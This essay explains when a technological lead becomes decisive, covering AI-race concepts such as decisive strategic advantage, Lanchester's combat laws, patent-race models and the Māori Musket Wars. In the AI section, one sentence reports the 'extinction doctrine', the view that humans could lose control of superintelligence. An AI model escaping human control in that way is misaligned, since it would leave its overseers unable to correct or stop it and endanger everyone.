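# How a decisive technological advantage changes the outcome of competition between rivals

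## What makes a technological advantage decisive?

A technological advantage is decisive when it is large, lasting and usable enough that the other side can't feasibly do anything to make the contest competitive again. Strategists use the idea to explain conquests and arms races. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to ask whether the first country or company to build very capable AI could dominate everyone else. The opposite is parity, in which rivals have roughly equal capability and neither can impose an outcome. A new technology changes how matched rivals compete, but when only one side has it, it can change who survives as an independent actor.

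The machine gun helped the attacker when only one army had it, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Within a few decades, both sides had it, along with barbed wire, and it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

Industry gave Europe a similar advantage on a larger scale. In 1790 Europe and India each made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. By 1900 Europe made 62 percent, China six and India less than two, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Industry doesn't explain all of that control, because Europeans held much of the Americas long before they had steam engines. Yet no single European power took over the rest. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo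 (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, points out that several nations were always at the technological frontier and kept one another in check.

### Size, duration and convertibility

In this section, the leader is the actor ahead in a technology and the follower is the actor behind it, whether they are tribes, firms, countries or blocs. The size of the leader's advantage is how much more it can do than the follower at a given moment. The duration is how long it takes before the follower can do as much. The convertibility is the extent to which the leader can turn the advantage into control over others. Any two of these properties may not be enough to decide the outcome.

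A technological advantage can fail to be decisive because it is too brief, too small, or of no use against the rival. Suppose two islands, Norrey and Sutter, fish the same strait. Norrey builds a steam gunboat that could sink Sutter's whole sailing fleet in an afternoon, but winter gales close the strait for five months, and Sutter's shipwrights copy the boat before it reopens in spring. Now suppose instead that Norrey's boats stay half a knot faster than Sutter's for fifty years. Norrey wins more of the chases, but Sutter builds six boats for every five of Norrey's, and the fishing grounds stay divided as before. In a third case, Norrey's engines are far beyond anything Sutter can make for fifty years, but they are too heavy for any hull. Norrey uses them to pump mines and grind flour, which has no effect on Sutter's fishing because Sutter feeds itself and buys nothing from Norrey.

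The point about heavy engines is the weakest part of this account, because fifty years of extra income would pay for many ordinary warships. Much of the argument about AI depends on the possibility that extra income could buy military strength in this way.

A leader can pull further ahead in discoveries each year while its follower needs less and less time to reach the leader's current position. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay argued that even if AI develops gradually, one project could build a decisive lead by keeping its discoveries secret. A later self-criticism, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), withdrew a central step of that argument because the essay had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows but the gap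 in time stays at three seconds. This corresponds to a world in which every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If nine-tenths of the leading project's new ideas instead come from public research, the effect is like a strong tailwind pushing both cars, so that the distance still grows slightly but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, separates two measures of a lead in months. The raw lead is the gap divided by the follower's present speed, and the catch-up time is how long the follower would need to close the gap if the leader stopped. The catch-up time is longer because the follower slows down as the gap narrows. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, but diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who have it to those who do not, closes a fixed share of whatever gap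 remains. The more the follower relies on diffusion, the more the raw lead understates the catch-up time. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts, the catch-up time is the raw lead multiplied by (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u. When diffusion contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, that factor is about two, so a six-month raw lead takes about a year to close.

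Turning a technology into a decisive advantage depends on organisation at least as much as on invention. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and at first saw the carrier as a source of spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* presents this as a warning to the United States that a country can invent a technology such as AI and still lose the advantage to whoever reorganises around it.

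### What the follower can do

Whether a lead is decisive depends on the follower too. Its possible responses are few enough to list.

- It can adopt the technology, by buying, copying, stealing or reinventing it. This takes adoption capacity: the money and organisational flexibility an actor needs to take up a new technology effectively.
- It can counter the technology by other means. Most countries have preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles to carriers of their own, as Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's 2010 book of that name, reports.
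- It can ally, either with other followers or with the leader. Many states able to build nuclear weapons chose to align with the United States and accept the obligations of an alliance.
- It can submit, or drop out of the contest and hope that the leader leaves it alone.
- It can attack early. A preventive attack is one made now to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later.

Horowitz's earlier dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*, gives a shorter list of responses for states that face a military innovation: adopting it, countering it, forming alliances or shifting towards neutrality. Submission and early attack should be added to the list when the follower fears for its independence and not just its rank.

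These responses address different parts of the problem. Adoption shortens the lead. A good counter makes the leader's technology less useful even though it is as advanced as before, so that the carriers still exist but cannot safely come close. A coalition of followers pools resources until the leader no longer outweighs its opponents. An early attack exploits the time before the leader can use what it is building. Submission does nothing to restore the follower's position, and alliance with the leader can gradually become submission. A lead has become decisive when the follower has no feasible option better than submission. A response is feasible only if the follower can afford it, organise it and finish it in time.

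### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It has grown exponentially since 2012, and the largest training runs in 2025 probably used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, a summary of an expert review. A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable yet built.

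Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do, though definitions vary. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, cites OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, requiring AI to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A country could meet the first definition well before the second, so the choice of definition matters when judging who is ahead.

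Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experts reserve the word for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so that capability grows faster and faster. This could turn a short head start into a very large gap.

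### First-mover, economic and strategic advantage

A first-mover advantage is an initial, time-limited lead, regardless of what follows from it. In AI, the lead might be in the models themselves, in how widely an economy uses them, or in the hardware that runs them.

An early lead can grow into a decisive economic advantage (DEA), a concept Sytsma introduces. In a DEA, the lead compounds through the economy and widens the gaps in productivity and income. The leader's constraints loosen while the follower's tighten, until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance. Because a DEA depends on the gap widening beyond the follower's power to correct it, a modest lead can qualify, while a huge one that is shrinking does not. The study models the conditions that separate the two cases.

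A DEA is a structural capacity, which a country can have without intending to dominate anyone or being able to coerce its rivals. A country with ten times its rival's income may not want to give the rival orders, and may be unable to enforce them if the rival is well armed. The study is less clear about how permanent the condition is. It describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" once the feedback takes hold in its preface, but denies that the outcome is permanent in its conclusion. The formal definition falls between the two, since it excludes large outside shocks and refers to "relevant strategic timescales". This standard is more useful because a follower locked out for thirty years may lose everything it was competing for.

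The strictest standard is decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's definition, which Sytsma quotes, requires an advantage, in technology and otherwise, great enough for "complete world domination". Later writers have loosened the definition. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, an actor has a DSA if it can use AI to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. Others use different terms. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term. But Amodei's phrase, at least, describes a lesser advantage, because a country can be militarily superior to every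 rival without being close to dominating the world.

A DSA is also relative to the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since a state that can wreck its enemy but cannot survive retaliation does not have a DSA. Kokotajlo illustrates this relativity with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means winning about nine times in ten. Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939 stood some 400 points above the entire world of 1910, but Germany still lost to its contemporaries. These are guesses by a self-described non-historian, but they show why a lead over the past does not determine the outcome of a contest in the present.

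Like a DEA, a DSA is an ability that its holder might not use successfully. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck. In Sytsma's account, a DSA can produce a DEA, but a DEA can also arise without a DSA, and whether economic dominance then becomes political or military dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and choice. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores whether the leading AI country could reach a DSA through growth alone, without aggression or breaking any international norm, though it describes its conclusions as speculative.

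### Whether leads in AI fade or compound

Most technological leads have faded. Sytsma notes in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay with the same title as the RAND study, that Britain lost its monopoly on industrial machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. As Kokotajlo remembers it, England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried the blueprints out.

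Those who expect AI advantages to be short-lived argue that the technology spreads easily. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI leads erode quickly, in large part because gains in computational efficiency speed up everyone's development, and calls the opposite belief the "durable lead assumption". Forethought is sympathetic to the idea that one country could pull away, but finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer, since followers can copy what the leader had to discover. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, military uses should spread fast if civilian companies drive the progress, but early adopters keep more of their lead if the important military uses come out of defence research or if only the richest can afford the compute.

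An advantage in AI may compound because AI, unlike earlier machinery, may do the research that produces its own successor. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming superiority, because any gap can only widen once AI systems carry out AI research. In their account, proponents of the "extinction doctrine" largely share the expectation of rapid progress but predict that humans will lose control of superintelligence, which would leave no human winner. Proponents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the balance between states.

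A lead in AI may compound even without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma's essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that catching up in models does not close the gap in how widely an economy uses them, and still less the gap in data centres and chips. The essay responds to the many observers who thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had proved that leads in AI cannot last. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. But income from a lead in use can pay for more hardware, which widens the lead. The fading of past leads in looms and semiconductors is therefore evidence about AI only to the extent that AI resembles them in how fast followers can copy it and how much the leader can use each advance to make the next.

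The belief that a technological advantage compounds has consequences whether or not it is true. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race driven by hopes of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage would itself endanger the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state convinced that AGI will give its rival a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to go to war before the rival develops it.

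## Why can a modest edge produce a one-sided result?

A small lead can decide a contest. If every loss makes the next one more likely, two nearly equal sides can end with one mostly intact and the other gone. Some contests also give almost the whole prize to whoever finishes slightly ahead, and a rival who expects to finish behind may stop trying. Engineers and economists have built simple mathematical models of these effects, but the models only partly fit real battles and firms.

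### Lanchester's laws of combat

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations for the casualties in a battle between two armies. Let A and B be the number of soldiers each army still has. Let a and b be their effectiveness, meaning the rate at which each soldier puts enemies out of action. The square law applies to armies with guns, whose soldiers can all aim at any enemy within range:

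dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

An army's losses under this law depend on how many enemies are shooting, but not on its own size. The linear law applies to hand-to-hand fighting, where each soldier can attack only one opponent at a time:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Here each army's losses depend on the size of both armies. The same equations also apply to artillery that fires into an area without choosing targets, because a larger army then takes more hits.

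If two armies have A and B soldiers, with effectiveness a and b per soldier, then under the square law aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so an army's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Under the linear law, aA − bB stays constant, and strength is effectiveness times numbers.

If 1,000 soldiers fight 1,000 others with equal weapons, the two armies wipe each other out under either law. If one army's weapons are twice as effective, it wins with 500 soldiers left under the linear law, because 2A − B stays at 1,000 throughout the fight. Under the square law, 2A² − B² stays at one million, so the better-armed army wins with the square root of 500,000, or about 707, soldiers left.

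The extra 207 survivors come from a feedback loop in which the weaker army inflicts fewer losses as it shrinks, so more of the stronger army's soldiers survive to keep fighting. Suppose every hundred soldiers in the weaker army put one enemy out of action each minute. At first, the stronger army loses 10 soldiers a minute and the weaker army loses 20. By the time the weaker army is down to 500, the stronger army still has 791, and it loses 5 a minute while inflicting nearly 16. The ratio of losses has risen from two to one to more than three to one with the same weapons, whereas under the linear law it stays at two to one until the end.

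A side with a much smaller edge also wins. If its weapons are 20 percent better, about 408 of its soldiers survive under the square law and 167 under the linear law. If they are 1 percent better, about 100 and 10 survive, and the enemy still has nobody left. The equations do not include luck, so no general could rely on a 1 percent edge to win a real battle.

Under Lanchester's square law, numbers matter more than quality. An army of 1,200 with ordinary weapons beats an army of 1,000 with weapons 20 percent better, and an army outnumbered three to one has to be nine times as effective per soldier to match its opponent. *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke, 2023) explains that extra weapons both destroy more of the enemy and spread the enemy's fire over more targets, while better weapons only destroy more of the enemy. Quality can still win if the gap is wide enough. Johnson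 and MacKay (2015) illustrate Lanchester's laws with the Wagon Box Fight of 1867, in which Crazy Horse had superior numbers and surprise but still faced bad odds.

Vandenbroucke also extends the square law from a battle to a whole war by giving each country a steady flow of new weapons. The war can reach a stalemate if each side's output exactly replaces its losses, but almost any imbalance grows until one side runs out of weapons. If neither country starts with a stockpile, the square law applies to production, so a country that makes twice as many weapons can win with weapons only a little more than a quarter as good. A simple version of this model reproduces the pattern of ship losses in the Pacific War between Japan and the United States, but this is a weak test because Vandenbroucke fitted the model to that one war, whose result was already known.

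### How well the laws fit real battles

*Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Rubio-Campillo, 2016) tested Lanchester's laws and two competing models on more than a thousand land battles from 1620 to 1905. In the logarithmic model, an army's losses depend on its own size and the enemy's effectiveness, but not on the enemy's numbers. The fatigue model is the same, except that both armies fight less effectively as the battle goes on.

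Each run simulated the battles of one of four periods. The program started every battle with the armies at their historical sizes and drew the ratio of their soldiers' effectiveness at random. It then applied one of the four models until one army had lost as many soldiers as it did in reality. Rubio-Campillo ran each model a million times for each period and kept the runs whose casualties came closest to the recorded ones.

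The fatigue model fit best by a wide margin in every period. Among the 500 closest runs, the logarithmic model appeared only for the seventeenth century, and neither of Lanchester's own laws appeared at all. The linear law did better when Rubio-Campillo accepted looser matches, but the square law never did.

The models that fit best do not include the square law's feedback, which makes it harder to explain one-sided victories by that feedback. But the feedback is strongest when one army is nearly gone, and most battles stop long before then. The table continues the example of two armies of 1,000, one twice as effective as the other.

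| Model | Stronger army when the weaker has 900 left | When the weaker has 500 left | When the weaker has none left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 951 | 791 | 707 |
| Linear | 950 | 750 | 500 |
| Logarithmic | 949 | 707 | Both dwindle towards zero |

For armies of equal size, the models' predictions barely differ until the weaker side has taken very heavy losses. The historical evidence for choosing between them therefore comes mostly from battles between unequal armies. If the armies are of equal quality, the square law implies that the larger one should lose fewer soldiers than the smaller one, while the logarithmic model implies that it should lose more. The actual losses were closer to the logarithmic model's prediction.

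Quality did matter in these battles. In the best-fitting runs for battles before 1702, soldiers in the army that lost the smaller share of its troops were on average about 2.4 times as effective as their opponents. The ratio fell to about 1.9 for the next century and a half and 1.6 after 1861. Rubio-Campillo suggests that armies became more alike as they standardised their training and tactics. All four models did worst between 1793 and 1860, when the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars transformed European tactics. So the equations seem least reliable when methods are changing fast, which is also when a new advantage is most likely to appear.

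### How decisive is superiority?

In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins. Economists usually allow for luck by using a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's resources into its chance of winning. If one side commits x and the other y, the most common version gives the first side's chance as

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The number m measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. With 20 percent more resources than its rival, the stronger side wins about 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 71 percent when m is 5 and 97 percent when m is 20. To win 90 percent of the time, it needs nine times its rival's resources when m is 1, but only 55 percent more than its rival when m is 5 and 12 percent more when m is 20.

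Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, credits the formula to Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how people compete for prizes such as government favours. Lanchester's laws are the limiting case in which m is infinite. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a coin toss. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe m as a measure of noise. Each side's performance is its military capacity multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. When m is high, the random factors are seldom large enough for the weaker side to win.

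In war, an open battlefield and good information make superiority more decisive. Refuges, confusion and tired victors make it less decisive, because the losing side can keep some of what it has. A defender's advantage is a separate factor, which Jia and Skaperdas represent by giving one side's capacity extra weight, so that equal armies no longer have equal chances.

In markets, p can stand for a firm's share of sales instead of its chance of winning. If two firms sell the same product and buyers can easily compare prices, the slightly cheaper firm may make nearly all the sales. Differences in taste, location and habit lower m, so a slightly worse firm keeps most of its customers.

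In research, the value of a small lead depends on what the runner-up gets. A patent can give the whole prize to a laboratory that finished a week before its rival. If rivals can imitate the discovery, they lose less by finishing second. The weaker laboratory also sometimes gets lucky and finds the answer first.

Repetition makes a small edge more decisive. Suppose one side has a 55 percent chance of winning each engagement (a 20 percent edge with m at 1) and whoever wins most of the engagements wins the war. Over 101 engagements, the stronger side wins the war about 82 percent of the time, as if m had risen from 1 to about 8. Over 1,001 engagements, it almost never loses. These figures assume that the engagements are independent. If a single surprise, such as a broken code, affects all of them, luck does not average out this way.

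The long run is worse for the weaker side if winners carry their gains into the next round. Hirshleifer's *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000) concludes that one side is then likely to end up dominant unless superiority does fairly little to decide the outcome. According to Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), rivals can go on coexisting with no ruler above them only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

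Nobody has a good estimate of m for most real conflicts. Jia and Skaperdas found very little empirical work on the question, partly because data on battles are scarce. The percentages above show how sensitive the result is to m, but a government can't use them to work out which m it faces.

### When the follower stops trying

A weaker side may also choose to commit less. Under Tullock's formula nobody ever gives up completely, because a side that commits nothing loses everything, even to an opponent who commits almost nothing. Hirshleifer's 1989 article offers an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio:

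p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k plays the role that m played before. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. Now a side that commits nothing keeps some share of the prize, just as a country that surrenders may keep some of its wealth because the victor cannot find and seize all of it.

Hirshleifer works through a case with k at 0.04 in which one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side commits about 66 units of resources. The second does best by committing nothing and keeping about 7 percent of the prize. Neither can do better by changing course, so one side makes all the effort and takes nearly all of the prize without a fight. The asymmetry could also come from a difference in effectiveness or costs.

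Patent races show how a much smaller gap could have this effect. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, consider two firms whose chance of making a discovery rises with the time they have spent looking for it. The patent is worth pursuing for one firm alone, but both would lose money if neither quit. One firm starts a day earlier. As long as it continues, it will have more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a competitor. At that point the follower still expects a loss and would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never enters, whether the lead is one day or ten years.

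The result is less extreme when firms can hide their progress for a while. In another of the paper's models, each firm can take one step towards the patent per period, or two steps for more than double the cost, and it sees its rival's move only afterwards. Firms that are level take two steps, at least when they are close to the patent. If one firm falls two or more steps behind, it drops out and the leader slows to one step per period.

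Suppose two rivals are racing for a patent worth 100, and the leader has one step left while the follower has two. A single step costs 8 and a double step, or sprint, costs 20. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would save money by taking the single step, but then the follower could sprint and force a tie. If the leader were sure to sprint, the follower would quit. Both therefore have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 60 percent of the time and the follower quits 76 percent of the time. The follower gets the patent in only about 5 percent of such races, although it would have had an even chance if it had been level.

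A follower stays in the race because it hopes to become the favourite, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. This can happen if research has stages and the follower happens to finish an early one first, or if the follower can advance before the leader notices. As the delay in observing a rival shrinks towards zero, a competitor that is even slightly behind gives up. Secrecy can therefore keep a contest going, at least in this model.

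Adding more randomness weakens the result but doesn't reverse it. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader still tries harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reaches a similar conclusion for a two-stage race. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), pairs of people played such races in a laboratory experiment, and average effort was highest when the players were tied.

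But followers often fight back. When the small company Transmeta unveiled a low-power chip in 2000, Intel promised to match it by the following year. After Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, the public project brought its target date forward by two years. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, uses these examples to argue that most earlier models leave out the effect of a firm's past work within a stage on its present chance of success. In Doraszelski's model, accumulated knowledge continues to improve that chance, so a firm with a lot of it can ease off while its rival cannot. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, though it may work less hard early on if knowledge brings increasing returns.

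Whether followers give up may also depend on how profitable catching up would be. Philippe Aghion and co-authors, in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), distinguish firms that are level with their rivals from firms that are behind. Tougher competition pushes level firms to innovate, because getting ahead lets them escape it. It can discourage firms that are behind, because catching up would only let them compete in a market with thin profits. Tougher competition can therefore make an existing gap harder to close.

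Whether a follower quits or fights seems to depend on the conditions of the race. A one-day lead is decisive only when the follower cannot leapfrog the leader, the race is unprofitable if both compete, and second place is worth nothing. Unlike firms, countries that fear for their independence may keep competing at a loss when the alternative is worse.

### Skill against equipment

The main objection to applying this mathematics to technology comes from the political scientist Stephen Biddle. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that how armies use their forces often matters more than their equipment. Since the First World War, capable armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups and defending in depth. In Operation Goodwood, in Normandy in July 1944, the British attacked with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but stalled against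 a deep defence. If Biddle is right, the number and quality of each side's weapons are a poor guide to who will win.

Statistical work on battles is consistent with this. Jia and Skaperdas describe a 2002 study by Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt that used historians' codings of battles since 1600 to estimate what helps an attacker win. Better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, and better morale and better intelligence raised it by about 26 points each. Superior numbers also helped, but superior technology had no statistically significant effect.

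That last finding is weaker than it looks. The historians knew who had won when they judged each army's leadership and morale, so they may have rated the winners higher on both. Data on heavy equipment are often missing. Most armies in such a collection also had broadly similar weapons, so the estimate has little bearing on cases such as New Zealand's Musket Wars of the early nineteenth century, when some Māori tribes had many guns and their neighbours had few.

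Biddle's evidence undermines the assumption that better equipment makes an army more effective, but it does not refute the arithmetic of small edges. In Lanchester's equations, a and b stand for what soldiers achieve with their weapons, so bad tactics lower them just as bad rifles do. A gun that is 20 percent better may give no edge to an army that advances in the open, and an army with worse guns but better officers may have the small advantage that grows.

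Skill and technology can also reinforce each other. According to Biddle, the American-led coalition's advanced weapons were so destructive in the 1991 Gulf War partly because Iraqi troops had prepared their positions badly. He argues that a more skilful opponent with Iraq's equipment would have done the attackers much more harm. A follower that cannot obtain a new weapon may therefore still reduce the leader's advantage by changing how it fights.

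## How have rivals responded to a weapon they lacked?

In 1807 or 1808 the Māori tribe Ngāti Whātua changed how it fought and defeated a rival tribe that had guns. About 500 warriors of the rival tribe, Ngāpuhi, had marched south from the far north of New Zealand with a handful of muskets. Ngāti Whātua and its allies attacked first, while Ngāpuhi were settling down to a meal at Moremonui. According to *The Musket Wars*, a programme by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, the Ngāti Whātua leader Murupaenga ordered his men to drop to the ground as Ngāpuhi raised their guns. The shots went over their heads, and they closed in with hand weapons before Ngāpuhi could reload.

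A Ngāpuhi chief named Hongi Hika survived the battle by hiding in a swamp. He lost an uncle and two brothers in the fighting, according to *Hongi Hika*, a biography on the government history site NZHistory. He concluded that Ngāpuhi needed far more muskets, though the defeat could have convinced him that they were useless. Over the next three decades, muskets spread from the northern harbours to nearly every tribe in the country, in conflicts now known as the Musket Wars. These wars make a good first case because the same weapon reached similar societies at different times.

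### Ngāpuhi's lead

A single musket was a poor weapon because its smooth barrel made the bullet tumble and swerve, so a lone musketeer would struggle to hit anything more than 50 to 100 metres away (Stockley, 2020). European armies made up for this by firing in massed volleys. The guns that reached New Zealand were often worse than those armies' own. Most were cheap trade muskets, which Birmingham gunmakers often assembled from parts the military had rejected (Bentley, 1997, *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*). A British officer who saw them in 1820 was astonished that anyone feared them.

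Ngāpuhi gained their lead because more European ships called at the Bay of Islands than at any other New Zealand port, which gave them a near monopoly on the gun trade, according to *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022). One early raiding party of 800 men carried only 35 muskets. In 1820, visitors estimated that there were about 500 muskets at the Bay of Islands. Hongi then travelled to England, and on his way home in 1821 he stopped in Sydney and traded most of the gifts he had received for 300 muskets. That September, the Bay of Islands contingents of his army had about 2,000 men and 1,000 guns.

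In the first raids, guns worked mainly through fear. Bentley quotes a Ngāpuhi veteran of an 1819 expedition that had four guns and three marksmen. When the expedition reached a fortified village, or pā, the defenders climbed their towers to throw stones and stuck out their tongues at the attackers. The marksmen shot them down. The people inside had never seen a gun, took the noise and smoke for the work of a god, and stopped defending themselves.

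Once their rivals lost their fear of muskets, Ngāpuhi had to win by firepower. At Tāmaki, now Auckland, in 1821, the Ngāti Pāoa tribe had about 100 muskets against Hongi's 1,000. At Rotorua in 1823, the Te Arawa tribes reportedly had only one musket. Both charged anyway and forced Ngāpuhi to retreat and regroup. Hongi recovered by adapting a traditional wedge formation so that his musketeers stepped out to fire and went back inside when the enemy charged. Bentley credits this tactic with saving Ngāpuhi from near defeat in both battles, so even ten times as many guns did not guarantee victory.

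The worst slaughter came in 1822 at Mātakitaki, where about 5,000 people of the Waikato tribes had taken shelter from 3,000 Ngāpuhi. Gunfire from across a river caused panic, and a bridge over a deep ditch collapsed under the people trying to escape. Up to 1,500 died, many trampled or smothered in the ditch.

Ngāpuhi also used their lead in muskets to get more of them. In the 1820s a musket at the Bay of Islands usually sold for eight to ten large pigs or about 120 baskets of potatoes. Hongi brought home about 2,000 captives from each of his campaigns of 1818 and 1821, and put them to work growing food and preparing flax to sell to the ships. Ngāpuhi bought more muskets with the proceeds and used them to take more captives.

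But Hongi almost never occupied the land of the people he defeated. He wanted to raise his tribe's prestige and avenge earlier defeats, and he named his muskets after those defeats. For a few years Ngāpuhi could destroy almost any opponent in the North Island, and they used that power for raiding.

### Buying guns, building forts and running away

The other tribes hurried to get muskets, and often paid more than Ngāpuhi did. One gun could cost as much as 200 baskets of potatoes or 25 pigs. Some Māori starved while their tribes sold food to ships. European collectors wanted preserved tattooed heads, and when traders began offering a musket for two heads, captors killed hundreds of people to supply the market.

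Ngāpuhi could not stop this trade, because the sellers gained from arming both sides. When Ngāpuhi besieged a pā at Tauranga in 1832, one European trader supplied the attackers and four others supplied the defenders. At another siege that year, in Taranaki, the defenders let some of the besieging Waikato warriors come inside to sell spare muskets and ammunition. In 1831 a missionary at Tauranga noted that each boy there had two or three guns and each man ten. By Hepburn-Roper's count from Sydney shipping records, over 18,000 muskets went to New Zealand during the 1830s, about one for every four or five Māori alive in 1840.

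Tribes also made attackers' guns less useful by rebuilding their pā with deep trenches, rows of palisades and raised firing positions. This worked best for tribes that also bought guns, since defenders needed them to use the firing positions.

Others made peace or looked for stronger allies. After Mātakitaki, Ngāpuhi released several high-ranking Waikato women, and Hongi's niece married the brother of the Waikato leader Te Wherowhero. Ngāti Whātua later encouraged Europeans to settle at Auckland, hoping they would help keep Ngāpuhi away.

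Groups that could not arm in time often fled. The Auckland area was mostly deserted from 1825 to 1835. Flight saved lives, but it also spread the war to people who lived further from the ships. In 1822 musket-armed rivals from Waikato drove the Ngāti Toa tribe out of Kāwhia, on the west coast. The tribe's leader, Te Rauparaha, gathered a coalition, moved south and seized land around what is now Wellington. From there his forces devastated tribes in the South Island. The coalition later quarrelled over resources, and in 1835 two of its member tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, took a ship to the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east.

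The people of those islands, the Moriori, had a law against killing. They met to decide whether to fight, and chose to keep the law and offer to share the islands. The invaders killed about 300 of the perhaps 2,000 Moriori and enslaved the rest. Only 101 were left in 1862, although they have descendants today. It is hard to call this a failure to adopt a weapon, because the Moriori had little warning and hardly any trade, and their law ruled out the weapon's main use.

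Most estimates put the death toll of the Musket Wars at between 20,000 and 40,000, from a population of around 100,000. The lower figure has better support. In *Taupori Māori*, an article in the national encyclopedia Te Ara, the demographers Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai estimate that war directly or indirectly killed perhaps 700 people a year between 1810 and 1840, or about 21,000 altogether. They put deaths from all causes at 4,000 a year and think that new diseases did more damage than war. Nobody kept count at the time, and both the victors and the missionaries had reasons to exaggerate.

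### How much do the muskets explain?

Historians disagree about whether muskets caused these wars and how much they helped to win them. Angela Ballara, who wrote *Taua* (2003), a large study of the period, argues that the wars would have happened anyway. In Ballara's view, tribes fought over old grievances as custom required, and muskets made the fighting more destructive. Ballara accepts that muskets had "an accelerating effect" (quoted in *The Earlier Musket Wars*, newzealandwars.co.nz).

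Paul D'Arcy, a historian of the Pacific, is sceptical about the musket itself. He cites cases across the region in which warriors waited for musketeers to fire, then overran them as they reloaded. The historian James Belich gives much of the credit to the potato. It was easier to grow than the traditional sweet potato and had fewer ritual restrictions, so captives could grow it while the men were away. It also kept well on long journeys, which let armies travel further and sustain longer sieges.

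These claims can be reconciled. Ballara explains why tribes fought, but a quarrel over an old insult doesn't determine who wins. D'Arcy's examples fit Moremonui, where there were only a few guns, better than Tāmaki, where the same kind of charge nearly worked before failing. Potatoes explain how Ngāpuhi could send such large forces against distant enemies.

The best evidence that muskets affected who won is the timing. Ngāpuhi lost when they had a handful of guns, won almost everywhere from 1818 to the mid-1820s, when they had most of the guns in the country, and lost their dominance as others caught up. This evidence is not conclusive, because Ngāpuhi had other advantages whose effects can't be separated from those of the guns. The ships that brought muskets also brought iron tools and buyers for their crops, and Hongi was an unusually good general.

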